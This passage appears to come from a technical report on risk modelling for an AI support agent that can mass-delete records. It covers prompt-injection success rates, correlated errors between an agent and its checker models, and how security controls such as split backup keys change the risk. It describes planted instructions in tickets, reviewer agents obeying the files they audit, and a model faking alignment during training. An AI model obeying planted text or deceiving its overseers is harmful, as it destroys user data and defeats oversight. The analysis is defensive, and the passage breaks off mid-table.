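The models in that competition are no longer the newest. For later ones, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own tests. VentureBeat has reported Anthropic's published figures for two earlier models.

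| Model | Test | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | 16.5% within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, instructions in the chat itself | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
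| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, instructions in outside content | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 7.03% on one attempt, 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears three times, and its highest rate is 400 times its lowest. The attacks, the places where the instruction could appear and the number of attempts differ between the tests. A company that copied the lowest figure into A2 would be describing an agent that reads tickets and attachments with a test of chat messages. The example's 0.10 lies between the rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts.

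The formula for repeated independent attempts doesn't fit these data. At 0.2 per cent per attempt, attacks on Opus 5 should have succeeded within 15 attempts about 3 per cent of the time, but the measured rate was 2.0 per cent. The gap is much wider for Opus 4.6, where a rate of 17.8 per cent per attempt should have made success within 200 attempts practically certain, yet the attacker failed in more than a fifth of cases. The most likely explanation is that nearly every attempt fails in some scenarios, while in others an attempt succeeds early. A rate measured for the number of attempts the company expects is therefore safer to use than one extrapolated from a single attempt.

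A result of zero needs the same care. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent will meet, the true share of vulnerable situations could be as high as 2.3 per cent. They aren't, and attackers will look for the vulnerable ones.

Comparisons between models also depend on the attacker. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which replays 85 recorded agent sessions and inserts an instruction at a point an outsider could reach. The report advises caution in comparing models because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, and because a recorded session can behave unexpectedly when a different model takes over.

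A company can build a similar test for its own agent by replaying real tickets, inserting instructions wherever a customer can write, and counting how often the agent sends a mass deletion to a copy of the database. This would measure A2 for the agent and harm in question, but not A1, because every test begins with an attempt.

### Expert estimates

Analysts ask experts to estimate values for leaves that nobody can count or test. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has made the most systematic attempt so far to collect such estimates for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capability test scores are inputs to a risk model, not measures of risk, because they leave out who would attack whom, and how.

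*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The analyst picks representative attack scenarios and divides each into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. The analyst first estimates these factors for attackers who don't use AI. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

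Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every factor from these ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible annual losses.

SaferAI models attackers who use AI against other targets, whereas the support agent is itself the target, so its numbers don't carry over. Its division into factors does. Suppose experts expect two attackers a year, each of whom gets planted text to the agent twice. That is four attempts a year, or one third of an attempt per month. If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in a month is

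1 − e^(−1/3) = 0.28,

close to the 0.30 in the example. If the experts would accept anything from one to 20 attempts a year, A1 could lie anywhere between 0.08 and 0.81.

Such wide ranges are typical for this part of the problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance that a step succeeds. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. But it also suggests that experts are better able to estimate A2 than A1.

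Murray and colleagues also had language models simulate the experts. The models gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often predicted smaller increases in the quantities and gave narrower ranges. The narrower ranges aren't necessarily better, since nobody knows the true values. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can point out which estimates they think are wrong.

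*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that few people know both AI development and the area where the harm would occur, and that consulting them is expensive. Language models are a possible substitute, but the workshop's participants worried that nobody had yet validated them for this purpose.

### The case against attack probabilities

Some risk analysts think that estimates of what attackers will do are misleading, however carefully experts make them. The best-known statement of this view is Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They were answering Ezell and colleagues, who had claimed that estimating a terrorist attack is not fundamentally different from estimating a natural disaster or a mechanical failure. Ezell and colleagues multiplied the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds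 and its consequences.

Brown and Cox start with an attacker who knows the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem too hard, and carries out the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker used it to choose. A different attacker might have little idea which attack would work and copy the attack ranked most likely, which would make any ranking come true.

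Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A succeeds with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect plan B and defend only against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40 per cent chance that it won't and the attacker will switch to A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defence between the two plans saves 576,000.

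Brown and Cox's own figures don't support their further claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans. They reason that the attacker will sometimes find that neither works and give up. Such an attacker does attack less often, but succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.72, compared with 0.60 for one who does no research and tries B.

Past attacks can mislead too. In another invented example, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. But skilled attackers had mostly chosen A and unskilled ones had mostly chosen B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A:

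| Attackers | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Strengthening the defences against A pushes the skilled attackers towards B, where they do better.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't account for knowledge that terrorists have and analysts lack. They are right, but this rules out less than they suggest, because an analyst who doesn't know what an attacker has discovered can still list what the attacker might discover, as Brown and Cox do in their own example.

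The objection affects some of the support agent's leaves more than others. Few people who plant text in tickets will have read the company's risk analysis, so self-defeating estimates are a minor worry. Attackers' private research is a serious worry, because anyone can send the agent harmless-looking tickets and watch what it does. This makes A1 and A3 the least reliable figures in the tree. A2 is more reliable if the company measured it against an attacker that adapts.

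### Working without a single attack probability

One response is to rate the likelihood of attacks as low, medium or high. This avoids false precision, but "low" is still a guess about what an attacker will do, so Brown and Cox's objection also applies to it. A rating is also harder to prove wrong. If analysts call attempts "unlikely" and three occur in a year, they can still claim that three a year counts as unlikely.

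Levine (2012) instead derives the probabilities of different attacks from a model of the adversary's aims, including the analyst's uncertainty about how the adversary weighs them. Unlike fixed probabilities, these estimates change when a new defence makes an attack less attractive. Their accuracy depends on how well the analyst understands the adversary.

The company can also assume that somebody attempts an attack and report the probability of loss in that case. Setting A1 to 1 and leaving everything else unchanged raises the monthly probability of permanent loss from 0.0035 to 0.0075. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it isn't comparable with the monthly figures for accidents, and a manager who forgets that it assumes an attempt will overestimate the risk from attacks.

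Results that assume an attempted attack are more informative when calculated separately for each attacker profile, because an average can hide large differences between attackers. For example, a curious customer who plants an instruction might have a 0.02 chance of making the agent follow it and no access to the backup. An extortion gang might have a 0.50 chance of making the agent follow its instruction and a 0.30 chance of destroying the backup. The probability of permanent loss is about 0.0025 in a month when the customer tries, mostly from accidents that could have happened without the attempt, and about 0.17 in a month when the gang tries.

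Brown and Cox's own remedy is to replace each doubtful probability with a range and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. Ranges for A1 and A2 alone move the result a long way:

| A1 | A2 | Permanent loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.0018 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0035 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0075 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.031 |

The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest, but some decisions are the same in every row. If the company halves F3 by testing its backups more often, the result falls by 42 per cent in all four rows, because the backup branch multiplies everything else.

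The value of A3, however, can change which option is better. Suppose the company can afford to halve either F3 or A3. If A3 is 0.01, halving F3 is better: it lowers the chance that the company cannot restore the records from 0.0595 to 0.035, while halving A3 lowers it only to 0.055. If A3 is 0.30, as with the gang, halving F3 lowers the chance from 0.335 to 0.32, while halving A3 lowers it to 0.19. Brown and Cox's rule favours halving A3, because its worst result is 0.19, compared with 0.32 for halving F3. A break-even analysis would find the value of A3 at which the better choice changes, and the company could then ask its experts only whether A3 is above or below that value.

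## Correcting for events that are not independent

The monthly figure of 0.0035 comes from multiplying the probabilities of the leaves. This is correct only if the leaves are independent, meaning that one event doesn't change how likely another is. Analysts usually assume independence, but the assumption is hard to justify for the support agent, because one mishap can cause several accidents and one attacker can carry out several steps. The result can then be badly wrong even if the probability of every leaf is right.

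### Accidents with a common cause

In a common-cause failure, a single event makes two or more parts of a system fail. Suppose an engineer renames a field in the customer database. The agent still uses the old description, so it selects the wrong records and deletes them. The restore script also refers to the old field name, so it stops with an error. F1 (the agent misreads an instruction and starts a mass deletion) and F3 (the backup fails to restore) then happen together.

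Suppose such a change happens in one month out of 500, a probability of 0.002. The analysts slightly lower the probabilities of the remaining causes of F1 and F3, so that the totals for F1 and F3 stay at 0.02 and 0.05. The probability of losing the records through accidents alone still rises from 0.0015 to 0.0033.

The analysts correct for this by adding a common-cause node for the database change and connecting it to both OR gates, as they would any other shared event. The node is easy to draw, and ordinary fault tree software can compute the result. Thinking of the cause is harder. It helps to take each pair of events in a cut set and ask what software, supplier, staff or schedule they share. Estimating the probability is also hard, because there is almost no data on such a rare cause.

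A plain common-cause node is correct only if the change always breaks both things. If it breaks the restore only half the time, the analysts need a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened.

### One attacker behind several steps

An extortion gang that wants a ransom for the records has a reason both to plant the instruction and to destroy the backup (A3), but the independent calculation treats these events as unrelated.

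Suppose A3 happens in a third of the months when the agent obeys a planted instruction, and never in other months. The agent obeys one with probability 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, so the overall probability of A3 is still 0.01, and the probabilities of the other leaves are also unchanged.

In a month with a successful instruction, the restore fails with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)(1 − 1/3) = 0.3667.

In any other month, a loss requires an accidental mass deletion (0.0298) and an accidental backup failure (0.05). The probability of permanent loss is therefore

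0.03 × 0.3667 + 0.97 × 0.0298 × 0.05 = 0.0124,

about 3.6 times the independent figure. Over a year, the risk goes from about 4 per cent to about 14 per cent.

Nearly all of the increase comes from the attack-only cut set {P, A1, A2, A3}, whose probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.01. This cut set previously made up about 8 per cent of the sum of the cut-set probabilities, and it now accounts for about 80 per cent of the risk.

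This changes what the company should fix first:

| Improvement | Fall in risk if independent | Fall in risk if A3 follows a successful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Halve F3, the accidental backup failures | 42% | 10% |
| Halve A3, the deliberate destruction of the backup | 8% | 38% |

An analyst who assumed the events were independent would spend the money on backup tests, even though restricting access to the backup account would reduce the risk by nearly four times as much.

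Attackers may also wait until they can see that the backup is down. The figure of 0.0015 for {P, A1, A2, F3} would then be too low, because it was calculated as if a successful instruction coincided with a failed backup only by chance. In the extreme case, where every successful instruction comes in a month when the backup is down, the cut set's probability is 0.03, or 20 times higher.

### When the checker shares the agent's mistakes

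Companies often have a second model check an agent's work. In a tree, the agent's mistake and the checker's failure go under an AND gate. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if the two events are independent.

Suppose a checker must approve every mass deletion and misses 10 per cent of mistakes in general. Multiplying the two probabilities lowers F1 from 0.02 to 0.002, but this assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the agent's. If the checker is a copy of the agent's model, it may misread the same tickets. If it misses half of the agent's misreadings, the correct figure is 0.01. The analysts therefore need the checker's miss rate on this agent's mistakes, not its general accuracy.

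That miss rate can be very high. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed a correct and a wrong version of each piece of code, all written by the same ten models. Seven of the reviewers accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong versions. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. None was much more likely to reject a wrong version than a correct one. This doesn't prove that the reviewers shared the blind spots of the models that wrote the code, since they may just be poor reviewers. The reason makes little difference to the tree, because a checker that passes 80 per cent of mistakes removes only a fifth of the risk.

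Using a different model for the check seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was also small, and the mixed pair still missed more than 40 per cent of the errors.

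Using a different model for the checker gives no protection if the agent and the checker read the same hostile text. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines AI reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In several cases, the reviewing agent loaded the file as its own instructions and obeyed the rules it was supposed to audit. Similarly, if the support desk's checker reads the full ticket, text planted there is a common cause of A2 (the agent obeys the planted text) and of the checker's failure. If the company showed the checker only the proposed database command, the checker would be harder to mislead, but it could no longer tell whether the customer had asked for the deletion.

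### Copies and near-copies

A company that runs many copies of one agent has a similar problem. Suppose three copies vote on each deletion, and each misreads a given ticket with probability 0.01. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in 10,000. If the copies always misread the same tickets, the majority is wrong once in 100, as often as a single copy.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed among the wrong answers. This rate of shared errors is a suitable measure for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the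 agent's, because such a checker passes an error only if it makes the same one.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared training data may explain this similarity, though these comparisons don't rule out other causes. A company that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get a pair with unusually similar weaknesses.

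Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this weakens a vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If k models have errors with an average correlation φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

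All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. An answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human readers. Some items were ambiguous, so the models' answers to a few of the 51 may be defensible. Kohli calculates that differences in difficulty explain only a small part of the shortfall in the vote's accuracy.

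Other tests give the same picture with different figures:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judge models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.
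- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.

These tests involve answering questions, not deleting records, so an analyst shouldn't copy their correlations into the support agent's tree. But the tests are good evidence against assuming a correlation of zero.

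The techniques that developers use to make models safe may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 0.1, which is ten times the failure probability of a single safeguard that fails with probability 0.01.

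Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods: feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and supervision of a strong model by a weaker one. In their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that pretends during training to share its developers' goals and a task where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

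Combining techniques with different weaknesses looks more promising. One such pair is debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations, although both could fail if a model generalises from its training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. Their table helps analysts find common causes of failure but gives no probabilities for them. It records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, so two techniques with the same entries could fail at very different rates.

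### Four hazards at once

In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested what happens when an agent meets several hazards together. They took 618 tasks from a simulated set of nine apps, such as email, payments and shopping. For each task they built a clean version, versions with one hazard each, and a version with every hazard that suited the task, usually four, which gave 3,678 versions in total. Every version of a task had the same instruction and correct result, so any drop in the pass rate came from the hazards. Thirteen of the 16 models attempted every version four times, and the other three attempted every version once.

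| Hazard | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Planted text asks for an unrelated action (prompt injection) | 62.8% |
| A tool returns an error without saying whether the action took effect | 56.6% |
| A message asks for an action in an app that the task doesn't need | 53.6% |
| Somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task | 37.7% |
| All of them together | 31.3% |

The strongest models lost more percentage points than the weakest. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, fell from 96.6 to 56.0 per cent. On average, prompt injection did the least damage, and a polite request from one of the user's contacts, which need not involve an attacker, did the most.

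Lia and Dipta also calculated the pass rate to expect if the hazards acted independently. Agents kept 54 per cent of their passes under authority requests, the last single hazard in the table, and 90, 81 and 77 per cent under the other three. Applying all four shares to the pass rate without hazards gives an expected pass rate of 21.4 per cent, about ten points lower than the actual 31.3 per cent. All 16 models did better than independence predicts. Lia and Dipta suggest that the hazards often cause failures on the same tasks.

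Whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk depends on the gate. As with the credential that two teams drew as separate leaves, overlap lowers the result of an OR gate but raises that of an AND gate. The hazards here combine through an OR gate because any one of them could spoil a task. The support agent's records, however, are lost only if a deletion and a failed restore coincide, so overlap between those two would increase the risk.

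However, overlap can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 5 passed 35.4 per cent of tasks with authority requests alone and 45.8 per cent with all the hazards together, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern. If the hazards had only spoiled the same tasks, adding more could not have raised the pass rate. Several odd messages together may have made these agents more cautious, but the experiment did not test that.

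Of the failures that the grading software found with all the hazards present, 18.9 per cent did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Lia and Dipta treat this share as an upper bound because agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a failure may be missing from a single-hazard run by chance.

For the support agent, the most useful result may be that the rate at which agents mishandled the unclear tool error barely changed when other hazards were present. It was 49.7 per cent of runs when the error was the only hazard and 48.9 per cent when the others were present. This gives no reason to raise F2, the leaf for deletions that follow an unclear error, in months when somebody also plants an instruction.

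Lia and Dipta planted the hazards on purpose, so their study measures how agents respond to hazards but not how often hazards coincide in practice. Testing the agent also can't show whether the person who plants an instruction also destroys the backup, because that depends on the attacker.

### Conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent weaker links between events than a common-cause node can. Each event is a node, arrows show which events directly influence others, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. For the support agent, the analysts would draw an arrow from "the agent carries out an attacker's instruction" to A3. The table for A3 would give a probability of 1/3 if the agent has carried out the instruction and 0 if it hasn't. Evaluating this network gives the figure of 0.0124.

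*A Framework for Quantifying Safety-Critical Threat Scenarios Using Bayesian Networks* (Jahn, 2025) describes how to convert fault trees and attack graphs, which show the possible routes of an attack, into Bayesian networks. Each gate becomes a simple table. For example, the table for an AND gate gives it probability 0 unless all its inputs have occurred.

Analysts can also update a network with new evidence. In Jahn's invented example, the probability of a harmful scenario rises from 0.0051 to 0.101 when an attacker takes over one component. Analysts can also use the support agent's network to infer causes from effects. If staff find the backup destroyed, the chance that the agent has obeyed a planted instruction that month is still 3 per cent in the independent tree, but 100 per cent in the network, where A3 never happens otherwise. Staff would then know to stop the agent and look for missing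 records.

This correction requires more estimates. A node with five yes-or-no causes can need 32 probabilities, unless a gate or some other rule supplies them. Jahn warns that figures for new designs can have large errors and that realistic attack times are especially hard to obtain. The computation was manageable for 50 separate graphs of 80 nodes each, but the current method could be too slow for a single, heavily interlinked graph. Kolb and colleagues add that a Bayesian network can represent time and order only if it is dynamic.

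A network also includes only the dependence that the analyst builds into it. Jahn assumes that an exploit does not become more likely to succeed when an attacker reuses it on another system. That is doubtful for copies of one AI agent, since text that works against one copy will probably work against the next. An analyst would have to add the shared weakness as a node.

### A scenario for each attacker

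The company can also combine the results for different attacker profiles, weighting each by how often that attacker is active. Suppose the extortion gang is active in one month out of 30, with the same chances as before (0.50 of making the agent obey and 0.30 of destroying the backup). In eight other months, curious customers plant instructions that work 5 per cent of the time, but they can't reach the backup. Nobody attacks in the remaining 21 months.

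These figures reproduce the original averages exactly: A1 is 0.30, A2 is 0.10 and A3 is 0.01. But the risk is different:

| Months | Share of months | Probability of loss in such a month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang active | 1/30 | 0.172 | 0.0057 |
| Curious customers active | 8/30 | 0.0039 | 0.0010 |
| No attempt | 21/30 | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |

The total is about 0.0078, more than twice the independent figure, because both steps are much more likely in the same few months, when the gang is active. The calculation still treats the gang's two steps as independent within each active month. The gang is active in only 3 per cent of months but accounts for nearly three quarters of the risk.

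Managers usually find this easier to follow than a table of conditional probabilities. But each new kind of attacker needs its own estimates, and the share of months in which a gang is active is little more than a guess.

### Bounds on the unknown dependence

When the analysts can't estimate a dependence, they can calculate the lowest and highest results it allows. If they know only the leaf probabilities and allow any dependence, the monthly risk can be anywhere from 0 to 0.06, a range so wide that it is hard to use. The risk reaches 0.06 only if every deletion coincides with a failed restore.

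The range shrinks if the analysts still assume the accidents are independent and leave open only how A3 relates to the planted instruction. The risk is then at least 0.0032, if no attacker ever both destroys the backup and plants an instruction that succeeds, and at most 0.0124, if the backup is destroyed only in months when an instruction succeeds. These limits hold only if A3 has an overall probability of 0.01 and attackers can't time their attempts to coincide with a backup failure.

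The better repair still differs between the two ends, so a break-even analysis is useful here too. Halving A3 becomes the better choice when an attacker whose instruction succeeds also destroys the backup more than about 9 per cent of the time.

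## Testing whether a security control improves or weakens safety

If the attacker who plants an instruction also targets the backup, restricting access to the backup reduces the risk far more than testing backups does. But a restriction that keeps attackers out can also keep out the staff who need to restore the records. Before the company adopts a control (a measure to prevent, detect or limit an event), it should work out how the control affects both accidents and attacks.

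### Four relations between events

Kolb and colleagues cite *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Piètre-Cambacédès and colleagues, 2015) for the four relations used in choosing a form of tree. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) credits the same four relations to a 2010 paper by Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou.

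The original relations hold between requirements or measures. Kolb and colleagues redefine them for the harmful events in a tree:

- **Mutual reinforcement.** Event A reinforces event B if A is in every minimal cut set that contains B. Preventing A then makes B harmless. The reinforcement is mutual if the reverse also holds.
- **Antagonism.** Two harmful events share a condition, which feeds one of them directly and the other through a NOT gate.
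- **Conditional dependency.** Event B depends on event A if A alone is enough to cause B.
- **Independence.** Neither event changes the probability of the other, and neither reinforces the other.

In the support agent's tree, P (the credential permits mass deletion) reinforces every other leaf, because all six cut sets contain it. The reinforcement is not mutual, since no other leaf is in all six. There is also a conditional dependency, because destroying the backup (A3) is enough to make a restore impossible. The company's recovery from its own accidents therefore depends on keeping attackers away from the backup.

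F1 (the agent misreads an instruction) and A3 can count as independent under the definition above, because each also appears in cut sets without the other. But together with P they cause a permanent loss, so independence in this sense does not justify analysing two events separately. For antagonism, Kolb and colleagues also require that at least one of the two harmful events always occurs. Their own example of a locked door fails this condition, because on a night with no fire and no burglar, neither event occurs. Their definition for Bayesian networks, in which the shared condition makes one event more likely and the other less likely, is more useful.

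A company choosing a control has to compare the whole system before and after the change. Li and Hankin do this with a safety score and a security score. The analyst lists descriptions of safe and unsafe states, and the safety score is the number of safe descriptions the system matches minus the number of unsafe ones. The security score works the same way. Li and Hankin say a change has "conflicting effects" if it raises one score and lowers the other.

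Li and Hankin added a security patch to an existing case study of a pipeline, in which a pump and a valve must both switch off when a sensor reports an abnormal reading. If an attacker jams the connections and defeats the primary protection, a second protection called a reflex action should take over, but the patch accidentally blocks it. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, a published pipeline study, begins with a simpler case in which security and safety requirements conflict, and shows how its method helps to decide between them.

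The scores are easy to compute but crude, because every description counts equally. Even a control that improves security but leaves safety unchanged counts as mutual reinforcement. If the analysts have probabilities, they can instead compare the risk from accidents alone and the total risk, each with and without the control.

### Why AND and OR gates cannot show harm

In a tree with only AND and OR gates, adding another failure or attack to those that have already happened cannot prevent the top event. Analysts usually model a control in such a tree by adding a leaf for the control's failure, joined by an AND gate to the event that the control should stop. The support agent's tree includes the deletion limiter in this way. The new leaf can only lower the calculated risk or leave it unchanged, so even a control that locked all staff out of the backup would appear to do no harm.

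The first way round this is a NOT gate. Suppose the company encrypts the backup and divides the key between two employees, so that nobody can open or delete it alone. Let K mean that this rule is in force, G that an attacker who could previously have destroyed the backup also gets past the second keyholder, and N that one of the keys is lost. The company cannot restore the records if

F3 + A3·(¬K + G) + K·N,

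where ¬K means that the rule is not in force. Without the rule, the expression is F3 + A3. With the rule, it is F3 + A3·G + N. The rule makes the attacker's route longer, but it also creates a new way for the restore to fail.

Analysts can also use two top events, and must do so when the harm lies outside the original one. For example, if a control delays an urgent request to close an account, no records are lost, so the delay cannot appear in a tree for permanent loss. It would appear in a second tree for "an urgent request is not completed in time". The analysts can then calculate the results of both trees with and without the control, but the company still has to decide how many delayed requests it will accept for a given reduction in losses.

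The third way is to keep the gates and change the values of the leaves. Analysts calculate the risk once with the values for the present system and once with the values they expect with the control in place. This is the quickest method and needs no special software, but the diagram does not show why a value changed, so analysts should record the reason beside the leaf. The two tests below use this method.

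### Temporary permission to delete

The first control removes the agent's standing permission to delete thousands of records. Instead, staff grant it when a large deletion is due, and it expires soon afterwards. If the permission is active a tenth of the time, P falls from 1 to 0.1.

P multiplies everything else in the tree, so every result falls tenfold. The monthly risk from accidents alone drops from 0.00149 to 0.00015. The total drops from 0.0035 to 0.00035 if the events are independent, and from 0.0124 to 0.0012 if A3 follows a third of successful instructions. The control reduces the risk from both accidents and attacks, so it is a case of mutual reinforcement in the original sense.

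The tenfold reduction assumes that mistakes and attacks are no more common while the permission is in force than at other times, which may not be true. In F2, an unclear error makes the agent repeat or widen a deletion it has already started. If all such errors happen during large deletions that staff have just approved, the permission is always in force when they occur, and the risk from accidents falls by 60 per cent instead of 90.

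An attacker can also plant an instruction that does nothing until the agent has the permission. If every successful instruction waits like this, the total, assuming independence, falls only to 0.0020, a 44 per cent reduction. The company can reduce both problems by limiting the permission to the records named in the approved request, as well as limiting its duration.

### A backup with two keyholders

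The second control, the divided key, makes the backup harder to destroy, so A3 falls from 0.01 to 0.001. But an employee may lose a key or leave without handing it over, so F3, the chance that the backup fails to restore by accident, rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

| Monthly risk of permanent loss | Without the control | With two keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents alone | 0.00149 | 0.00238 |
| Total, if events are independent | 0.0035 | 0.0048 |
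| Total, if A3 follows a third of successful instructions | 0.0124 | 0.0056 |

The risk from accidents rises by 60 per cent because an accidental deletion is as likely as before but the restore fails more often.

Under independence, the chance that the company cannot restore the records is now

1 − (1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.001) = 0.0809.

Multiplying this by the 0.0589 chance of a mass deletion gives 0.0048. In the dependent model, a month with a successful instruction now has a one in 30 chance of ending with a destroyed backup, where before it was one in three. The restore therefore fails in such a month with probability

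1 − (1 − 0.08)(1 − 1/30) = 0.1107,

and the total is

0.03 × 0.1107 + 0.97 × 0.0298 × 0.08 = 0.0056.

The same control thus raises the total risk by 36 per cent in the independent model and lowers it by 55 per cent in the dependent model. In the independent model, the destruction of the backup is a rare event that seldom coincides with a mass deletion, so the second key has little to prevent. In the dependent model, the same attacker causes both events, and preventing one usually saves the records.

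Analysts should also ask whether an attacker could cause the new failure. An extortion gang could make the backup useless by destroying one of the two keys. The tenfold reduction in A3 holds only if the estimate already accounts for this attack.

If the storage system can require two people to delete a backup but only one to restore it, this removes most of the harm and F3 stays close to 0.05. If the system cannot separate the two operations, the company can issue three keys and require any two of them.

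For F3 to rise to 0.08, each key must be lost with a probability of about 0.016. The chance of losing at least two keys out of three is then less than 0.001, and F3 is about 0.051. The attack becomes easier because the attacker can now choose between two other keyholders. If each is vulnerable with probability 0.1, A3 falls by a factor of about five instead of ten. In both models, the total risk is still lower than without any control, at 0.0031 and 0.0048. These figures assume that key losses are independent, which would be wrong if all three keys were on the same server.

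### The break-even point

If the company's only options are the original backup and the two-keyholder version, the better choice in the dependent model depends on how often an attack succeeds. Let s be the monthly chance that the agent carries out an attacker's instruction to delete the records.

In a month with a successful attack, the control lowers the chance of permanent loss from 0.3667 to 0.1107, a gain of 0.256. In any other month it raises the chance from 0.00149 to 0.00238, a cost of 0.00089. The gain and the cost are equal when

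0.256 × s = 0.00089 × (1 − s),

which gives s = 0.0035, or about 0.35 per cent. The control is worth having if the company expects a successful attack more often than about once in 24 years. The example's figure of 3 per cent is well above that.

This question is easier than estimating the chance of an attack, because the company needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 0.35 per cent. Suppose one expert puts it at 0.5 per cent a month and another at 10 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but both are above 0.35 per cent, so the control is the better choice under either. If the estimates were 0.1 and 1 per cent, the disagreement would be worth resolving, because the better choice would depend on which expert was right.

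The threshold depends on the other values in the calculation. The most doubtful is the share of successful attackers who would also destroy a backup with no second keyholder:

| Share who would also destroy the backup | Monthly chance of a successful attack at which the control breaks even |
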